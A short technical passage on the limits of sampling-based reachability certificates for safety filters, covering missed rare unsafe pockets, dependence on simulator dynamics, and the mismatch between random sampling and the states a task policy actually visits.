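Even a large sample can miss a small unsafe pocket. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) warns that a conformal set may cover most outcomes and still miss an unlikely group far from the rest. If a pocket makes up one part in 100,000 of the region, there is only about a 26% chance that at least one of 30,000 random samples will land in it.

The certificate also depends on the simulator. Lin and Bansal run their rollouts under the modelled dynamics for a fixed time and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. A wet road that the model omits would invalidate the result for the car, no matter how many samples the tester drew.

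Finally, the guarantee holds for states drawn at random from the region, but a task policy does not visit states at random. If the unsafe 0.01% lies on the only route to the goal, the system could fail in every episode. The tester can reduce this risk by also sampling the states that the filtered policy visits, and resampling whenever the task policy changes.
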